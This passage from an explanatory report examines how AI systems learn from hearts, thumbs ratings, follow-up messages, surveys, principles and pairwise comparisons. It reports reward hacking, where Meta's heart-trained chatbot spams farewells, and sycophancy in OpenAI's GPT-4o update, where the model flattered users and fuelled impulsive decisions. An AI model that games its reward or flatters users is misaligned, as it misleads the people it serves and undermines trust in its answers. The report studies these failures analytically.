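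The losses are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues report them as percentages of the helpfulness score, 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because the zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. The differences in score are more informative. Meta trained the helpfulness model with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate version. Safety violations rose by a little over a percentage point in both. Han and colleagues say the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is a fair description of the moderate version but a generous one of the aggressive version.

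Users would have noticed the change in tone most. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. P[Love] was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it gave low scores to proper refusals because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Meta tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this had little effect, and it relied on the safety reward to compensate.

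The chatbot also began to say goodbye too much. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, because people often use the heart to close a conversation that went well. P[Love] captured the association between farewells and hearts but not the good conversation that leads to both, and a chatbot can say goodbye without having had a good conversation. The aggressive version answered meaningless input with one farewell after another, and Han and colleagues give "Bye! Sending Love!" as an example of the style. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

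Developers call this reward hacking, meaning that the system raises its score without producing what the score was supposed to indicate. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for responses that already score well on helpfulness, so that a farewell is rewarded only where it makes sense. They did not test this, and instead limited the damage by giving hearts a lower weight.

### Who reacts and who stays silent

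A heart rate averages over all messages, but a small group of users can determine most of it. Suppose companionship chats make up a tenth of messages and receive hearts at a rate of 0.82%, while everything else receives them at 0.02%. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as at Meta, and companionship chats receive 82% of the hearts. A new version that raises the companionship rate by a third will raise the overall rate by 27%, even if people who use the chatbot for work notice no improvement. This breakdown is invented, but Han and colleagues report that hearts cluster in bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Thumbs ratings have the same weakness because they are also optional.

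Follow-up messages come from a different selection of people and moments than hearts, which users give only when they are pleased. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from a free service that people used for everyday tasks. The second user message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat ones. Nearly all the feedback was negative, such as a correction, a complaint or the same request in new words.

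Praise is rare in these conversations, and it can be a misleading signal. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They also saw users congratulating the model for answering requests it should have refused. A developer who rewards every praised answer would reward those answers too. When a user stops writing, the record doesn't show whether they were satisfied or gave up.

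Finding the feedback also introduces errors. Liu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to search for it. On the fully labelled conversations, the model found 36% of the feedback messages, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Training sets built this way therefore miss much of the feedback and include many ordinary messages.

### Thumbs data and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and began to withdraw it the following Monday.

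OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They involved an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher training data. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

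This fits what Meta saw when it raised the weight on hearts, but it is weaker evidence. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. So the case supports the claim that thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy but does not show how much.

The failure of the pre-release checks is better documented. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they share the weakness of the training signal. If users reward agreeable responses in training, they will also reward them in the test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no formal evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the user data and later called this the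 wrong decision.

### The dispute over follow-up messages

Follow-up messages contain more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer who reads "You forgot to label the y-axis" learns what went wrong, not just that something did. Researchers disagree about whether training can use this extra information.

Liu and colleagues took responses that had drawn negative feedback and asked GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write new ones. They gave it only the original prompt in one condition, and added the old response and the user's feedback in the other. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new responses and tested them on two benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests from real users.

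| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without / with the complaint | WildBench, without / with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 / 6.68 | 28.7 / 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 / 6.86 | 28.0 / 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 / 5.86 | 49.0 / 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 / 6.32 | 51.7 / 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already precise. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

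A second reason is that the training data has the fine-tuned model produce the improved response from the first prompt alone, without the complaint that came after the first response. This teaches something useful when the complaint points out an arithmetic error, but when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, it teaches the model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

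Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on follow-ups without writing new responses. Their method computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the original response twice, first from the conversation up to that point and then with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for token i is

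A_i = log( P(token i, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(token i, given the conversation) )

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model writes "Yes, water is wet", and the user complains. If the model gave the comma after "Yes" a probability of 60% before the complaint and 6% after it, the signal for the comma is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. The word "Yes" keeps most of its probability, so training changes it little. When the user's next message is about something else, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing, so there is no need to detect feedback separately.

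Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests in the main comparison. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's responses beat reference responses, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The conversations came from a curated set, about 3% of WildChat, chosen because they contain signs of feedback. With a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval gain fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its performance on the hard prompts fell slightly below its level before training.

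Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the signal summed over a whole response equals the user's reward for that response minus a normalising term. This links the method to preferences, but the link is only as reliable as the model's interpretation of the user's follow-up. They warn that the method does not distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to push the model into unsafe behaviour.

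The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they use different methods, different base models and mostly different benchmarks. Liu and colleagues train a model to imitate a new response, while Kleine Buening and colleagues adjust the probabilities of words in an old one. Liu and colleagues also mention earlier work by Gao and colleagues on learning from the edits users make to a model's output. An edit gives the text before and after the change, so a developer doesn't have to guess what that user would have considered a better response.

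### Whether the judges hide the benefit

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback works but that evaluation fails to show it. They first dropped feedback that reflected only one person's taste, such as the vegan request, which left about half of the feedback. Then, without training any model, they asked one to revise a faulty response with and without the user's feedback, and asked a second model to judge whether the revision had fixed the problem. On 1,000 real cases, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

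When they asked the judge which revision was better without showing it the feedback, it picked the one written without feedback more often, by 55% to 33% for the large model. In the 215 cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem by the first measure, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that judges reward polish and overlook corrections that they could not have made themselves, and they think this explains the disappointing results of Liu and colleagues.

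The figures for real conversations are weaker than they appear. The judge that decided whether a problem was fixed read the user's feedback and checked whether the revision addressed it. A model given an instruction will follow it more often than one that was not, and following it need not make the response better overall. The judge also agreed poorly with a human check on 63 real cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement were 50%, this would mean that the judge and the human agreed 62% of the time. Some of the 215 cases are therefore probably mislabelled, and in some the judge may have been right to pick the other revision.

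The evidence from artificial errors is much firmer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted a known mistake, such as reversed cause and effect, into good responses to 500 difficult prompts and wrote feedback that pointed it out. Kappa in this experiment was 0.81. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%, but in the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback was correct, the judge picked it only 55% of the time. So model judges miss real corrections. This can only partly explain the earlier results, however, because Liu and colleagues used the same model judge for both benchmarks, and training on the complaints raised scores on one while lowering them on the other.

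Another limit is that users can report only what they know. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models do tasks for simulated users by day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that users seemed to approve of, judging by their reactions. In one customer-service setting, the simulated customer could not see whether the agent had completed the task. The model that judged the reactions interpreted them correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Simulated customers may be more polite than real ones, but the same problem arises when people thank an assistant for code they have not yet run.

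### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that a developer could solve all these problems, predict every click, heart and complaint perfectly, and still serve users badly. They call it an "inversion problem" when the real goal depends on a mental state that has to be inferred from behaviour. Their example is a smart pantry that watches what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. In the version from *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, the owner eats Doritos whenever they are in the house, so a pantry that predicts eating perfectly will keep buying them, even though the owner would rather eat something healthier.

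Predicting users' behaviour more accurately makes the problem worse, because the system then matches their habits more closely but gets no closer to what they want on reflection. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, say that modern algorithms are accurate but learn from behaviour shaped by psychological biases, so the fault is not technological.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn the argument into a mathematical model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. The user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the considered self still has something to gain from the next one with probability q. With probability p, the item triggers the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. The user leaves only when the considered self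 has nothing more to gain and the impulsive self has not been triggered.

Suppose a useful item is worth 1.5 to the user and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. Each useful item then brings a net gain of 0.5, and each item viewed after the considered self is done brings a loss of 1. On average, the user sees 1/(1 − q) useful items, followed by p/(1 − p) unwanted ones.

| Content | q | p | Average session (items) | Net benefit per visit |
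|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| More worth seeing | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7 | −1 |

The second and third rows have the same average session length. In either case, a platform would see engagement rise 25% from the starting point, but the user gains in one and loses half the benefit in the other. In the last row, a visit leaves the user worse off. The considered self decides whether to visit, so a user who foresees this stops coming. If a platform gradually makes its content harder to put down, sessions will therefore grow longer until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going cold turkey.

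In the model, the platform goes wrong even though it aims only to benefit the user, because it treats time spent as a revealed preference. The model also suggests that return visits, which Meta used to choose its signal, are better evidence than time spent, because the considered self decides whether to return. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some net benefit, and the cases in the second and third rows would both lead to return visits.

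The same doubt applies to thumbs and hearts. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may like it at that moment but, on reflection, want an assistant that tells them when they are wrong. *Aggregation* extends the point to professional judgment, noting that doctors' prescribing changes over the day as they tire. A system trained on all their decisions equally would also learn the effects of fatigue.

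In the model, a person's actual preferences are what they want on reflection, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Kleinberg and colleagues do not treat every impulse as harmful. They recommend that platforms use a small amount of other data to learn which content people regret. Some experiments go further and rank content by what users say they want instead of by engagement.

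*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI systems to help people work out what they want. The authors argue that deferring to people's choices leaves their mistakes in place, while nudging everyone in one direction ignores their differences. A system acting as a thought partner might avoid both problems. But it would also influence the preferences it was helping to uncover, so the developer could not treat the user's conclusions as independent evidence of what the user had wanted beforehand.

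## Asking people what they want

The owner of the smart pantry could tell it in one sentence to stop buying Doritos. No record of what the owner eats would show that wish, because the owner doesn't act on it. Statements can also include reasons and conditions. For example, a user might write "keep it brief, because I read these on my phone, unless the report is about my own team". An analyst who had only the user's clicks would need data from several reports about the team to find the exception, and might never find the reason.

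People can also say what they want from options they have never had. Economists rely on this for goods that nobody buys. Carson (2012) explains in *Contingent Valuation* that someone may be willing to pay to protect a wilderness they will never visit. This "passive use value" doesn't show up in purchases or trips, so a survey may be the only way to measure it. The weakness of statements is that people give up nothing by making most of them and can get them wrong without noticing.

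### Five ways of asking

| Instrument | Task for the person | Result | How it enters a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scale | Rate how much brevity matters, from 0 to 100 | A number for each attribute | As weights in a reward function |
| Contingent valuation | Vote for or against a plan at a stated cost | Yes or no | The share of yes votes at each cost gives willingness to pay |
| Hypothetical choice experiment | Pick one of several described options | One pick per choice set | The logit rule gives each attribute a coefficient |
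| Free-text instruction | Describe what you want | Text | A language model reads it along with the request |
| Written principles | Set rules for good responses | A list of sentences | A language model uses them to judge responses |

Importance scales are the simplest to use but the hardest to interpret. If a user rates accuracy 80 and brevity 40, an analyst can give accuracy twice the weight of brevity and add up the weighted scores for each response. But the user may not have meant "twice as much", and another user's 80 may mean something different. The Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences calls this a calibration problem. The ratings also don't specify how much each attribute varies between the options. Brevity may matter little to a user when the choice is between 90 and 100 words, but a great deal when it is between 100 and 2,000. A user can also rate everything 90, because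 a high rating for one attribute doesn't require a low one for another.

Contingent valuation makes people weigh a benefit against a cost. In a good survey, as Carson describes it, respondents read about a problem and a government plan to fix it, learn that everyone would have to pay through a tax or utility bill, and then vote on the plan. Each respondent sees one randomly assigned cost. Suppose 80% vote yes at $10, 50% at $50 and 20% at $100. Then half of the people value the plan at $50 or more. A cautious estimate of the average value counts each person at the highest of the three costs they would accept: 30% at $10, 30% at $50, 20% at $100 and the remaining 20% at $0. The average is $3 + $15 + $20 = $38, which doesn't require guessing how much more than $100 some people would pay.

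The method became famous after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Carson and colleagues surveyed the American public for the state of Alaska, using a 39-page questionnaire plus maps, photographs and show cards. They estimated that the public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Another team put the direct loss from cancelled recreation at about $4 million. Nearly all of the estimated loss was therefore passive use value, which was estimated only from survey answers.

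### From hypothetical choices to a price

In a hypothetical choice experiment, the researcher builds the options from attributes and varies each attribute independently. This is an advantage over sales records. If every subscription that cites its sources is also faster and more expensive, researchers cannot tell from sales which feature people are paying for. The answers count as ranking data in this report.

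Suppose two subscriptions to an assistant differ only in price and in whether the assistant cites its sources. When the version with sources costs $3 more a month, 60% of respondents pick it. When it costs $7 more, 40% do. Under the logit rule, the log of the odds equals the difference in reward, so with *s* for the coefficient on sources and *c* for the coefficient on each dollar of price:

s − 3c = log(60/40) = 0.405

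s − 7c = log(40/60) = −0.405

Subtracting gives 4c = 0.81, so c is about 0.203 and s about 1.014. Willingness to pay is the attribute's coefficient divided by the price coefficient:

s / c = 1.014 / 0.203 = $5 a month

This makes sense because the choices would split evenly at a premium of $5. Dividing one coefficient by the other also cancels beta. If respondents had the same tastes but half the beta, they would split 55 to 45 and 45 to 55. Both coefficients would halve, so the answer would still be $5.

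The division doesn't correct for people's tendency to ignore prices they don't have to pay. If respondents cared about sources as much as before but gave price half its usual weight, 67% and 58% would pick the version with sources, and the estimate would double to $10.

### How large the gap is

Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay hypothetical bias. To measure it, experimenters usually ask one group what it would pay for a good and have another group pay real money for it. The ratio of the two averages is 1 if there is no bias.

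List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 experimental studies in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3. Four later meta-analyses found smaller gaps: *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues), *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) and *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020).

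| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | About 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | Almost 2 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt (consumer goods) | 77 | 1.21 | – |

The medians are a better guide to a typical study than the averages. Murphy and colleagues had 83 ratios, ranging from 0.76 to 25.08, and the largest adds about 0.3 to the average but hardly moves the median. They also object to some of List and Gallet's data because researchers had used different methods to obtain the stated and actual values, which could account for part of the difference. For a good that people would really buy at $10, the typical experiment finds a stated value of around $14, and a few find far higher values.

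*In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reports Hu's comment that even the twofold gap might be an underestimate, because the experiments that measured real payments only mimic everyday shopping and participants sometimes know they are being watched.

The gap may be larger for larger sums. In Murphy and colleagues' model, a stated value of $10 corresponded to a ratio of about 1, and a stated value of $32.50 to a ratio of 2. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, because exaggeration itself raises a group's stated value. But Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for expensive products. Their suggested explanation, that people answering a hypothetical question can forget their budget, is plausible.

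Researchers agree much less about which way of asking is best. Marketing textbooks recommend conjoint analysis over asking people directly what they would pay. In conjoint analysis, people choose among whole products and the analyst works out the value of each feature. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the bias of such indirect methods was 10 percentage points larger than that of direct questions. Penn and Hu found that choice experiments reduce bias, and Murphy and colleagues found the same for choice formats in general. The comparisons differ because Murphy and colleagues count a simple yes-or-no question as a choice format, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question. Researchers disagree just as much about how the type of good affects bias. Three earlier meta-analyses found less bias for private goods than for public ones, another found more, and Atozou and colleagues found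 almost no difference, with medians of 1.41 and 1.39.

Some experiments find no significant gap. *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ between stated and incentivized choice experiments?* (Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler, 2025) reports pre-registered experiments with over 2,100 investors in Germany and France. Investors making hypothetical choices were not willing to pay significantly more for sustainable investments than investors whose choices had financial consequences.

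### Remedies

Researchers have tried three main ways to reduce the gap between what people say they would pay and what they would actually pay. "Cheap talk" warns respondents that people tend to exaggerate in surveys and asks them not to. A certainty follow-up asks how sure each respondent is, and researchers often count an unsure yes as a no. Consequentiality involves stressing that the answers matter, for example because a government will use them. Crane reports that Penn and Hu found that cheap talk reduced the gap by 41%, consequentiality by 95% and certainty follow-ups by 99%. If people say they would pay $20 but would actually pay $10, those reductions would lower the stated value to $15.90, $10.50 and $10.10 respectively.

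The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the analyst chooses how sure respondents must be, and a strict enough cut-off will bring almost any exaggerated estimate down to the real one. In an experiment the analyst can see which cut-off works, but in a survey about a wilderness there is no real payment to check against. In a broader comparison, Atozou and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.08 in tests that used some remedy and 1.58 in tests that used none. These were mostly different studies of different goods, so the remedies may not explain the whole difference, but most of the typical gap seems avoidable.

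If respondents use surveys to influence decisions, we can also predict when they will exaggerate. Carson and Groves show that if everyone has to pay once a plan goes ahead, a respondent benefits from voting yes only if the plan is worth more to them than it costs, as in a binding referendum. But someone who wants a new product has a reason to exaggerate how likely they are to buy it, since this makes its launch more likely and they can decide later. If the product is already on sale, they have a reason to understate their interest, because this might bring the price down. Carson reports that surveys do tend to overpredict sales of new products and underpredict sales of existing ones.

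On this view, experiments in which researchers repeatedly tell people that their answers have no effect are a poor guide to well-designed surveys. Carson prefers to compare contingent valuation with estimates from behaviour, such as what people spend on travelling to a fishing site. Across 616 such comparisons from 83 studies, the survey estimate was on average 0.89 times the behavioural one. This is good evidence against the claim that surveys generally exaggerate values twofold. However, travel-cost estimates are modelled values, not observed payments, and Carson notes a publication bias towards ratios that are either close to one or very large. Travel-cost estimates also cannot capture passive use value, since people who never visit a place incur no travel costs. Votes can capture it. In the small number of American cases where a survey closely matched a real ballot proposition, Carson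 describes the surveys as good and somewhat conservative predictors of the vote.

### Answers that ignore quantity

In one well-known study, shoppers in a mall said they would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil. Critics of contingent valuation concluded that respondents had a sum in mind for good causes and named it whatever they were asked.

Carson replies that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a respondent who cared about the survival of the species had little reason to distinguish between them. When Hanemann repeated the study with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, people offered significantly more for the larger share. Carson also counts 30 tests in which separate groups valued a smaller and a larger good and offered more for the larger one. In two of the most careful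 tests, on pollution off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, people valued the larger good almost twice as highly.

These results show that respondents don't always ignore quantity, but not that they respond to it by the right amount. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, proposed a stricter check, the adding-up test. Suppose one group would pay $30 to protect lake A, a second would pay $30 to protect lake B once A is safe, and a third would pay $35 to protect both. The larger good gets the higher value, but the answers fail the test because the two separate payments add up to $60 rather than $35. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed.

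Carson points out that the test is awkward to run, since the second group must imagine having already received and paid for something. He adds that students failed a similar test with coffee and pizza. This is a fair defence of the respondents, who are no more inconsistent than shoppers. It is a weaker defence of the figures, because a government comparing costs with benefits still has to choose between $35 and $60.

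### Answers that make a good impression

People also shade their answers towards what they think others approve of, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. The risk is greatest for questions about public goods, such as clean rivers, and for importance scales, because few people want to give honesty a low rating. It is hard to tell how much this contributes to hypothetical bias. Murphy and colleagues found more hypothetical bias when people answered in groups, such as in a classroom, as we would expect if social pressure played a part, but most of those groups were students. Penn and Hu later found that students were no less reliable than other people, which makes the group setting a somewhat more likely cause. The experiment with German and French investors is evidence against a large effect on unpaid answers, although a wish to look responsible could have raised paid and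 unpaid choices equally.

The usual remedies give respondents privacy. They can fill in a form without an interviewer, or the researcher can use randomised response, in which each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 70% say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 20 points came from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 40%. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is truthful, which protects the respondent but makes the method useless for personalising an assistant.

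### The dispute over contingent valuation

Hausman (2012) concluded in *Contingent Valuation*, after two decades of further research, that the method was hopeless. He named three unsolved problems: hypothetical bias, the embedding problem (which covers insensitivity to quantity and failures to add up), and the large difference between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up. He suspected that respondents were often "inventing their answers on the fly", and he wanted public decisions to give such surveys no weight.

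Carson answered in the same issue. He argues that the gap between what people will pay for a good and what they will accept to give it up is about as large in markets as in surveys, and that leaving a good out of the calculation amounts to valuing it at zero. Hausman would leave such decisions to legislatures, or to trustees who work out what it would cost to restore the damaged environment. Carson objects that restoration cost has no direct connection to what the public wants, and that this approach could in principle let someone destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and make up for it with grassland in Nebraska.

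Neither Carson nor Hausman is neutral. Carson led the economic part of the government's damage assessment for the Exxon Valdez spill, and Hausman edited the volume in which research sponsored by Exxon appeared. Both claim more than the evidence supports. If respondents merely invented their answers, the larger good would not have drawn almost double the offers in the best surveys. Carson claims that researchers have settled the big issues in the method's favour, or traced them to behaviour that also appears in markets, but he says little about the adding-up test. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) answers Hausman point by point but claims only that the debate is still open. A careful survey can probably show that the public cares about something and roughly how much, but less precisely than its dollar figures imply.

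### Instructions and profiles

People have little reason to exaggerate when they instruct an AI system, because the instruction takes effect at once. The usual problem is that they leave something out. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have ruled that out but never thought to mention it.

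A language model can use an instruction without a reward function. The developer places the text ahead of the request, and the model computes the probability of each next word given both, so the words "keep it brief" make short answers more likely. A profile works the same way, except that the system stores it and inserts it into every conversation. Neither involves training, and deleting the text removes its effect. Developers can also use statements in training by giving a reward model each user's description of their preferences as an extra input, so that it scores the same response differently for different people.

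In either case the model supplies the grounding function, and the user learns how the model interpreted the request only by reading the answer. People also vary in how well they describe themselves. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, a model predicted people's lottery choices slightly less well from their prompts than from their earlier choices.

### Letting the model ask the questions

If people leave things out because nothing brings them to mind, the system can ask. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview people before acting for them. In one task, the model had to learn which articles a person would like to read, and in another, when the person thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for the person to judge. The researchers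 then measured how well the model predicted the person's answers on new cases.

The interviews were often more informative than prompts people wrote unaided or examples they labelled. Participants also reported that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of. The questions may have reminded people of something they already cared about, which would be welcome, or put the idea in their heads, which would be less so. We cannot tell which happened from a better prediction score, because participants judged the new cases after the interview.

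Answering questions takes time, and a model that asks too many is annoying. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take this into account. They simulated how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, and rewarded the reply according to how well the whole conversation turned out. A clarifying question scores highly if it saves the user from correcting a bad draft later. In their study with real users, people were more satisfied and spent less time on the task. However, the simulated users in training were language models, which may answer questions about what they want more easily than people do.

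### From principles to comparisons and back

A developer can also write down what good responses look like in general. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained a chatbot on such a list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The method has two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
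2. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and a language model judges which of them fits a principle better. Developers train a reward model on these judgments and use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

The second stage turns a principle written by humans into ranking data. A model judges which of two responses better fits the principle. If it gives one response a probability of 80%, the reward model is trained on that figure. No human compares these responses, though Anthropic still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness.

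Bai and colleagues found that the resulting chatbot was less harmful than one trained with ordinary RLHF at a similar level of helpfulness. With too much training, though, it became preachy and padded its answers with stock reassurance. As with Meta's hearts, the chatbot had learned to do what raised its score. The principles are at least easy to inspect, and a reader can object to a written principle more easily than to a hundred thousand comparisons. The Stanford textbook lists how to reconcile principles with learned preferences as an open question.

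*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process by starting with comparisons and looking for principles that would explain them. A language model reads pairs of responses and proposes reasons why the annotator might have preferred one, such as "choose the response that gives a concrete example". The method groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the principles that best reproduce the annotators' choices form the constitution. To test the constitution, a model that sees only those principles tries to predict the choices.

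The result is a readable summary of a dataset, which can reveal a bias such as a taste for long answers. But it is a hypothesis about why the annotators chose as they did, not their own explanation. If the preferred responses were usually both longer and more polite, "prefer longer" and "prefer more polite" will predict the choices about equally well, and the annotators may have had neither in mind. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to show them a short polite response beside a long rude one.

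## Learning from rankings and pairwise comparisons

People who cannot describe a good summary can usually pick the better of two. Lambert points out that we can often judge between two answers long before we could write the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the same reason for collecting comparisons instead of example answers. But a comparison shows only which answer someone prefers, so turning comparisons into rewards requires an assumption about how people make mistakes.

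### From random errors to the Bradley–Terry model

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people who compare two things perceive neither of them exactly. Suppose a person who looks at option i experiences its reward plus a random error, r_i + ε_i, and picks the option with the higher total. They pick i over j when

ε_j − ε_i < r_i − r_j

The chance of picking i is therefore the chance that the difference between the two errors is smaller than the gap in reward. Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors, which give

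P(i ≻ j) = Φ((r_i − r_j) / (s√2))

where s is the standard deviation of each error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difference between two Gumbel errors, which underlie the logit choice rule, follows the logistic distribution instead, and this gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i ≻ j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and beta is 1.

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are hard to tell apart. If we scale both so that a reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance of picking the better option, a gap of 2 means 88% under Bradley–Terry and 89% under Thurstone. They differ more in how often they predict upsets. At a gap of 4, the worse option wins 1.8% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 0.7% under Thurstone. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the fitted models are usually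 very similar, and *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) also finds very little practical difference.

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, but the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. One can also derive the model without mentioning errors. In 1955 the statistician I. J. Good required that odds multiply. If the odds are 2.7 to 1 that a person picks A over B, and 2.7 to 1 that they pick B over C, the odds for A over C must be 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that this requirement leads to the Bradley–Terry model. An analyst can therefore accept the model without assuming Gumbel errors, and can test it by checking whether the odds multiply.

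### Luce's axiom and full rankings

To extend the model to more than two options, we need to know how the choice set affects the probabilities. The psychologist Duncan Luce gave an answer in 1959. Let T be a set of options, S a smaller set taken from it, and p_T(i) the chance of choosing i from T. Luce's choice axiom states that

p_S(i) = p_T(i) / Σ_k p_T(k)

where the sum runs over the options in S. When some options disappear, the others share out the lost probability in proportion to what they already had. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, stated for probabilities. It holds exactly when each option has a fixed positive weight and people choose in proportion to the weights, which is the logit choice rule with weights exp(r_i).

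The Plackett–Luce model applies this rule repeatedly to produce a ranking. The person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. For a ranking that puts option 1 first, option 2 second and option K last, the probability is

P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ K) = the product, for j from 1 to K − 1, of exp(r_j) / (exp(r_j) + … + exp(r_K))

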